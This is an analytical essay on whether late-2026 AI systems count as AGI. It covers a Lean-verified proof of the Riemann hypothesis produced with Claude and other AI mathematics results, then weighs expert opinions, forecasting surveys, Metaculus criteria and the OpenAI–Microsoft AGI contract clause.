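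*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that a weighted sum over the primes, minus its expected value, cannot rise much above √x anywhere in certain long ranges of x. Nearly all the difficulty is in this step. The second shows that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would eventually push this difference above that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry to rule out zeros with a real part less than ½, other than those at negative even numbers, because each would have a mirror image with a real part greater than ½.

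### What the computers checked

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of a paper that experts could read.

A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from Lean's axioms and what the kernel has already accepted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than having one AI check another's work, because the kernel applies fixed logical rules rather than making statistical guesses as a language model does. Programmers have also written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of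 them.

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

1. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the definition carefully.
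2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

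The first and third points matter because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. In Mathlib's version, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even numbers, must have real part ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that produced this formal statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

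Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof takes up more than 61 gigabytes, and that one independent kernel took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to check it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function.

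According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is much less likely than a mistake in a long proof that a few human referees have read. For the AGI question, it is safe to assume that the proof is correct.

### Shorter, but still hard to understand

The first version contained a lot of unnecessary code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers who tried deleting unused parts could remove only about 8%, and that the result never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, released two much shorter versions he had made with some colleagues and Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, while the other has about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new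 arguments.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 76,000-line version passed all his checks, including those run with six kernels. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with human researchers giving direction. But as ITHome notes, no mathematician had read the whole new version, and no paper accompanied it.

Many mathematicians find this frustrating. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, says that working through a normal proof should give someone a deep understanding of why the result is true. He said he did not yet understand the new proof. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was "super excited" but also found the proof "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted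 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Months earlier, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had said that mathematicians value proofs for imparting understanding as well as certainty.

Rubinstein is trying to supply the explanation, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms. It does not fully prove any of them, so the hardest part of the argument still exists only in Lean.

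The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (4 December) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Those rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The two years cannot start until a paper is published. In early December 2026, computers had verified the proof, but the institute had not recognized it as a solution and no human fully understood it.

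Whether the lack of understanding counts against AGI depends on what AGI means. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng thinks the result is not really mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement but has nothing to do with mountaineering. The helicopter still reaches the top, so her objection matters little if AGI means having certain abilities. Her comparison suggests a more serious doubt. A helicopter cannot climb a flight of stairs, and an AI model that achieves a very difficult result may likewise fail at much easier tasks.

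Explaining a proof is also part of a mathematician's job, and by December nobody had shown that Claude could do it well, though two weeks is too short to conclude that it can't. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument, and the cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 supports that expectation.

### How much of it was Claude's work?

Alpöge says that he and Claude both played large roles. In passages quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had the idea of combining two methods, one of them new and surprising, that worked in a simplified "toy setting". He says he then guided the project to a real problem that resembled the toy one, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

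Alpöge gives one example that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The proof adapts an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles an easier version of the hypothesis but relies on a property that ordinary whole numbers do not obviously have. Alpöge and Claude imitated this property with theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and linked many lifts in a chain. Claude suggested that for a sum up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were dozens of comparable moments.

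He also admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics that the proof uses. His contribution was therefore mostly strategic, in choosing the problem, recognizing a promising approach and judging that it was worth weeks of work. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told AFP that this made the AI look "more like a tool", but people do not usually have tools that understand the job better than they do. The AI seems more like a brilliant student who overtakes their research supervisor.

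An earlier attempt helps show how much Alpöge mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a result on a related question about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says it raised a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product and did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. According to MindStudio, the employee who ran the session was not a mathematician and mostly sent messages of encouragement.

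Claude failed when it was given only encouragement, then succeeded three months later with mathematical guidance from Alpöge. His guidance may not fully explain the difference, because other things had changed too. Anthropic may have used a better model in the autumn. OpenAI had also published useful mathematics in the meantime, and Alpöge's timeline starts with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Anthropic could separate these factors by giving the autumn model everything that was public by early October and the same kind of encouragement, but no mathematical direction. If the model found the proof again, Alpöge's guidance would have saved time but not been essential.

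There is less doubt that people needed the AI. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he did not think any human was about to find this proof. But hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing up his own proof without AI. The manuscript runs to more than 900 pages, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready. If it is correct, a human had also found a way to prove the hypothesis, though by a different route.

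Alpöge reached the result on 16 November, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, but he used a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The proof is therefore evidence about what Anthropic had developed internally, and only indirectly about Fable 5.2 or Astra.

### Other results, and how many attempts they took

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months of rapid progress. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI calls the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. On 19 July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about algebraic formulas. In this case, the model was already available to the public. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians have since verified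 the disproof.

In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another of the seven prize problems, this one about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever. According to the model's proof, it can stop being smooth. Mathematicians told AFP in November that the proof appeared to be correct, but nobody had fully vetted it.

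Credit for this result is harder to assign. According to Willison, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before making a breakthrough on 15 August. They then learned that an OpenAI team was using a similar approach. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI tackled the problem after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI denied all the allegations, Scientific American reports. Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind his results to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, but hardly anyone noticed because the Riemann proof appeared the same day.

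After its Navier-Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model on 6 October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

A total of 722 is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI selected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget to work on them. Astra solved two. At that success rate, a laboratory that tried 1,000 similar problems could announce about 29 discoveries, even though its model failed on 97% of them. Epoch's figure does not apply directly to OpenAI's manuscripts, which came from a different model and probably a larger budget.

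Two out of 68 is still a good result. Each of these problems was open when Epoch chose it, and most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of them on a limited budget. An AGI that matched an educated adult, or even a typical professor, could easily score zero. The low score is therefore no evidence against AGI, but it shows that open problems remain hard for Astra, even though it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

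There is less reason to suspect that a laboratory chose the Riemann problem because it happened to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, stresses that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Few of them expected it to be solved so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the date at 2035, and superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another prize problem by the end of the year.

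### Does the ability extend beyond checkable answers?

The main disagreement is about what else a system capable of such a proof can do. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". He fears this includes making AI better at building AI. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

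Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence that could prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky claims only that the ability extends to things people can test, and nobody has an automatic test for a good wedding. Both views could therefore be right if AI improves quickly where a computer can check the answer and slowly elsewhere. The proof would then be evidence of danger and rapid progress, but not of general intelligence.

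An automatic check lets developers train a model on unlimited problems, as Marcus pointed out. It also helps when the trained model works on a new problem. Suppose the model makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. If a checker can recognize a correct answer, the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, picking one of the 500 attempts at random gives only a 1% chance. A model that is usually wrong can therefore look very capable when it has a perfect checker, but no such checker exists for poems or business plans.

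However, this explanation is incomplete. Lean can check whether a finished step is valid, but not whether a strategy is promising. Endless valid steps lead nowhere, and no one could have found the proof by trying them at random. Somebody had to judge, weeks before the proof was finished, that long chains of theta lifts were worth pursuing. If much of that judgement was Claude's, it has an ability that could be useful in fields without a checker.

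The proof also weakens the complaint that language models lack originality. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unlinked areas. He did not say this to make things harder for AI. The proof is so long and rough that it is not yet clear how well it fits his description, but people who require creativity before they will speak of AGI will find it hard to ignore. They could still object that it shows originality in only one field.

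Experience so far suggests that skill in mathematics does not automatically bring other skills. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra in November, appealed to people working on hard mathematics, but many users found it poor at judging what they wanted.

The most direct evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that had not yet been published. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the answers could not have been in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

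The agents could write experiments that ran without errors, which a computer can check automatically, but they fell short when deciding whether an experiment answered an interesting question, which has no automatic check. Mollick saw the same pattern when Fable 5.2 wrote its 182-page economics paper. This also limits Yudkowsky's argument, because a computer can check only part of AI research. It can measure whether a change makes training faster, but not whether a new line of research is worth a year's work.

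The study is small, though, and its models are older than Astra. The judges knew the questions well and may have preferred their own answers. Reviewers at leading AI conferences also reject most human-written papers. Measuring how badly the agents did would require giving human researchers who had never seen the two questions the same amount of time to answer them, then having the same judges assess all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

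### Discoveries that would be better evidence

Another famous proof would now be only weak evidence of AGI. Suppose the leading model has a 90% chance of producing one in the next year if it is AGI, and a 75% chance if it is only very good at problems whose answers can be checked. (All the probabilities here are invented.) The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, so a proof would raise a 20% probability that the model is AGI to only about 23%.

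A discovery in a field where nobody can check the answer automatically would be more informative. For example, a model might propose an explanation for a disease that biologists don't understand, and predict the results of experiments not yet done. Laboratories independent of the developer could then do the experiments. These would eventually show whether the explanation was right, but they would be slow and expensive, so the model could not succeed by making thousands of guesses. It would have to pick the few ideas worth testing. If an AGI had a 30% chance of such a success within a year and a model specialized in checkable problems had a 5% chance, the ratio would be 6, and a success would raise the same 20% belief to 60%.

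History would be an even harder test, since historians can seldom run experiments. Researchers could give a model an uncatalogued archive and ask it to find something important. Without knowing which work was the model's, specialists would read it alongside papers by historians who had spent the same amount of time with the archive. To succeed, the model would have to identify what was missing from the documents and which of their writers had a reason to lie. It would also have to choose its own question, whereas Alpöge chose the question for Claude.

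To support generality, these results should come from the same model in several fields, without special training for each and with no more guidance than a new colleague would need. If one model made a great discovery in biology and another made one in mathematics, each would have shown ability only in its own field.

Failure to make such discoveries would also be evidence, but only after a fair attempt. If laboratories tried hard for several years and their models kept proving theorems while contributing nothing original to history or biology, that would be good evidence that the ability is limited to fields where answers can be checked. A single year without such a discovery is weak evidence, because experiments are slow and most human experts also go a year without one. With the probabilities used here, such a year would lower a 20% belief to about 16%.

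Mathematics could still provide one useful test. Claude could write an explanation of the Riemann proof for number theorists, who would study it and then try to extend the argument to a new problem without AI. If they succeeded, they would have learned something from the model, and mathematicians would have the understanding they say is missing.

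## Expert opinion, forecasts and formal rules for deciding

Tests like these take months or years. Reporters wanted a verdict on Astra within days, so they asked experts. Most of the outside researchers they quoted doubted that Astra was AGI, but for quite different reasons.

### What outside experts said about Astra

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and efficient adaptation, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

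Requiring every human cognitive ability is a very strict standard. An adult who speaks no Finnish fails at tasks that are trivial for a Finnish eight-year-old, but we don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence, because she could learn the language. Failing a trivial task would count heavily against Astra only if Astra kept failing after somebody had explained the task and let it practise. Walsh was also making a prediction, and Information Age quotes no example from him of such a task.

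Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to the question itself, calling AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Test designers call the thing a test is supposed to measure a "construct", and they need a reason to think that the scores track it. Johnson sees no stable construct behind "AGI". For example, the definition in OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If a government started paying parents to look after their own children, the list of economically valuable jobs would grow, and a system might stop meeting the definition without having changed. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson considers no easier to measure.

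Her argument better supports the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI than the conclusion that it is not, because without a construct there is no more basis for denying that it is AGI than for claiming it.

Mike Knoop of ARC Prize wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. The word "yet" implies that more evidence could settle the matter, but Johnson would dispute that until there is an agreed definition of AGI. Walsh, Johnson and Knoop have therefore not reached the same conclusion. Results on a better test might persuade Knoop that a model is AGI, and a long, unsuccessful search for childish failures ought to persuade Walsh. Johnson could accept both sets of results and still say that they measure something other than AGI.

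Other critics focused on OpenAI's numbers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from researchers that Astra's records depend on "heavy prompt optimization". That phrase poorly describes the ARC-AGI-3 result, where the higher score came from letting the model keep its reasoning and summarize old messages. The independent measurements that Live Science cites are a better reason for caution. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on the version of its Intelligence Index in use at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra did worse than Sol on an independent version of the GDPval test of office work. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the tie may partly reflect the old version being too easy to separate the best models.

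Estimates of how often Astra makes things up differ widely between testers. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, changed the figure to 2% on launch day, and later restored the original. Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own test. The two tests must measure quite different things, but outsiders cannot easily work out what OpenAI's figure means. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who accused companies of "benchmaxxing", found that the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model) did not even give the number of test items.

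### A sceptic who changed his forecast

François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests partly to show what language models lacked. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were a dead end for AGI, and that OpenAI had set progress back five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. In 2026 Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and called this belief "steadfast". But in August 2025 Chollet had told Patel that he had cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

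He did this because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which he did not consider AGI, had removed an obstacle he had expected to last longer, not because he had come to believe in larger models. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his view that simply making models bigger had run its course and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems.

Chollet's case illustrates how a release can be a sign that AGI is near without being AGI. His reaction carries more weight than an enthusiast's because he had said in advance what the models could not do, then changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive after they did it. Someone who praises every launch as a step towards AGI gives us almost no information by praising the next one. A critic might reply that Chollet saved his original position by treating reasoning models as something other than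 language models, and that may be so, but he still changed his forecast.

### Interest and knowledge

The people who know most about a new model usually also have the most to gain from calling it AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive would call the company's new model AGI with a probability of 0.9 if it was and 0.6 if it was not, because the claim helps to sell it. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An executive at a rival laboratory would be more reluctant, and might call the model AGI with a probability of 0.3 if it was and 0.02 if it was not, which gives a ratio of 15. An admission from Anthropic or Google that OpenAI's Astra was AGI would therefore have been much better evidence than any such claim from OpenAI.

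Employees of a laboratory see models that the public has not seen, so their forecasts deserve attention. But this knowledge is more useful for judging whether AGI is near than whether Astra is AGI. Once Astra was on sale, outsiders could test it themselves, and OpenAI's advantage in judging it shrank every week. Jensen Huang learns a great deal about demand for AI from selling processors, but much less about what a particular model can do. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave neither a definition nor further evidence.

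A launch announcement also includes praise from people outside the company, but the company chooses whom to quote. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, comparing the model to a "discerning lawyer". It also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model his organization had tested. Kamradt's praise is more believable because ARC Prize refused on the same day to call the model AGI. But ARC Prize has its own interest, since it exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI and would need a new purpose if that gap closed.

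Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Gary Marcus answered Huang's post within hours, calling it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester replied that Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI but then moved the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet he had made, and that several of these look more like superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, although Forrester has its own published verdict to defend. Marcus says that Astra falls short of conventional definitions, and the most convincing way to show this would be to grade it against the ten-ability definition he helped write.

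These interests are a reason to prefer statements that others can check, such as a score on a named test, to general impressions of how intelligent a model seems. They do not show that a statement is false.

### What surveys ask

Surveys of many experts reduce the influence of any one person's interests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions the same panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

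The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Someone who held both median answers would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This person's overall chance would not reach 50% until some years later. The question is also about whether the panelists agree, and they might take years to accept that a system had qualified.

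The definition makes the date even later, because to count as AGI a system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A model that beat the best tenth of accountants, programmers, translators and nearly every other kind of desk worker would not qualify if it were only as good as an average psychotherapist or judge. Fable 5.2 almost qualified in November 2026 under Ethan Mollick's less demanding definition. A person could agree with Mollick and still answer 2050 to the institute's question.

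An older and larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), shows how much wording matters even when definitions look nearly identical. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, the researchers had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be possible, not what businesses would adopt.

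| Question | Year by which the combined forecast reached 50% |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The answers are 69 years apart, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and clearly described, while "occupation" reminds them of responsibility, colleagues and everything else that a list of tasks leaves out. Whatever the reason, the researchers plainly did not have one settled date in mind, and a headline that gave only one of the dates would misrepresent what they believed.

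New models seem to move these forecasts. A year earlier, the same survey had put the 50% date for every task at 2060. The date then moved 13 years closer in about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its progress, and forecasts that can shift this quickly need wide margins of error.

Both surveys took place before Astra's launch, so neither assesses it, but they can supply a starting probability. A 40% chance by 2050, spread evenly over 24 years, is a little under 2% a year. Someone who therefore starts with a 2% belief that this year's best model is AGI, and then sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, should end up at about 17%. That is a large increase, but they should still think the model is probably not AGI in the demanding sense the institute uses.

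### How Metaculus would decide

The prediction site Metaculus needs more than a general definition, because somebody eventually has to declare each question settled. Two of its best-known questions ask when a developer will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. Each has a list of requirements, and a single system has to meet all of them:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
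|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can exchange text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which one has to work out what a pronoun refers to | On a large multiple-choice exam, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average |
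| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, using suitable robot hardware |
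| Unity | Be one integrated system that can, for example, explain its exam answers | The same |
| Median forecast on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Because a system needs to meet every requirement, the question resolves on the date of the last one:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅)

Here T₁ is the date when a single system first meets the first requirement, T₂ is the date when a single system first meets the first two, and so on up to T₅. The overall median can therefore never be earlier than a forecaster's median for the hardest requirement alone, and it can easily be later. For example, if two requirements are still unmet and each has an independent 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that both are met by then is 25%.

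The model car shows how one odd requirement can determine the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will meet all the other requirements for general AI by the end of 2027, but thinks a robot has only an even chance of assembling the Ferrari by October 2032. This forecaster's median date cannot be earlier than October 2032. If Metaculus removed the car, the date might become several years earlier without any new evidence about AI. The car is a sensible test for someone who thinks AGI must include physical skill, but Mollick's definition and the Forecasting Research Institute's both largely leave that skill out.

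The list for weakly general AI rules out models trained on more than ten SAT exams, and training data drawn from much of the web almost certainly includes more than that. Strictly applied, this rule could disqualify Astra on school mathematics, even though Astra solves research-level problems and GPT-4 already scored above the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics in 2023. OpenAI could train a version without the exams, but it has no commercial reason to do so. The list also refers to the Loebner Prize, which has not taken place since 2019, so the people who run Metaculus would have to judge what would have won it. The forecast of August 2028 is therefore partly a prediction of whether somebody will choose to carry out the right demonstration and how strictly Metaculus will read its own rules.

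These peculiar lists still have an advantage over Brockman's "AGI era" because they were written years in advance and forecasters will find out if they are wrong. But the lists reflect what looked difficult around 2020. Someone drawing up requirements in late 2026 would not start with pronouns, and might well add learning on the job, which neither list includes.

### The contract that had to define AGI

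OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to settle the question. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". A later system that counted as AGI would fall outside the licence. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that this exclusion was originally meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use.

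At first, OpenAI's own board had the power to decide whether a system met the charter's definition of AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that Microsoft's commercial terms would not apply to a system the board judged to be AGI. Siegler calls this a huge conflict of interest, since the board could free OpenAI from an obligation by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

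Microsoft got more protection when it invested another $10 billion in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to, and Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion at the time. The figure of about $100 billion that The Information reported in December 2024 is the combined maximum for OpenAI's earliest investors.

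The documents that Willison quotes require only the ability to generate the profits, so the board could in principle have attributed that ability to a system while OpenAI was still losing money. Some coverage suggested that the company had to earn the money first. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away.

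The threshold was also rising. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports on a Microsoft memo from January 2023, according to which the target return would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. After four such increases it would have been about $191 billion, even without inflation:

92 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 191

If the AGI threshold followed this target, the same system could have qualified one year and fallen short the next. The two companies with the most money at stake seem to have agreed on a schedule for changing the threshold.

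Profit is a bad measure of AGI, although it appeals in contracts because it is easier to count than intelligence. A narrow system might earn $100 billion by designing one extremely successful drug, even if it could not do other tasks, such as planning a meeting. A true AGI might earn very little if three rivals released equally good systems within weeks and all of them cut their prices.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Either way, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they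 would decide. Siegler thought a panel was better than leaving the decision to the board, but wondered how it could define AGI when the companies could not.

The panel might have been very informative, because its members could have examined unreleased systems and would have had no product to sell. None of the people who commented on Astra had both advantages. But the panel would have faced the problem that Johnson describes, and billions of dollars would have depended on its verdict, so the losing side would have had a strong reason to attack whichever definition it chose.

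The companies dropped the trigger in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that its own licence would run until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison reads the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, so AGI does not seem to have prompted the change.

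Two companies with skilled lawyers and direct access to the technology tried using their own board, a profit test and a panel of experts, then replaced all three with dates and a payment cap. This does not prove that AGI is impossible to define, because they were looking for terms that were commercially acceptable to both. An agreement can set the consequences of calling a system AGI but cannot determine what the system is able to do, much as a law can make people adults at 18 without making them mature overnight.

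Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months after the companies dropped the clause. By then, nobody had a contractual duty to check the claim, and Microsoft no longer had a strong financial reason to object to it.
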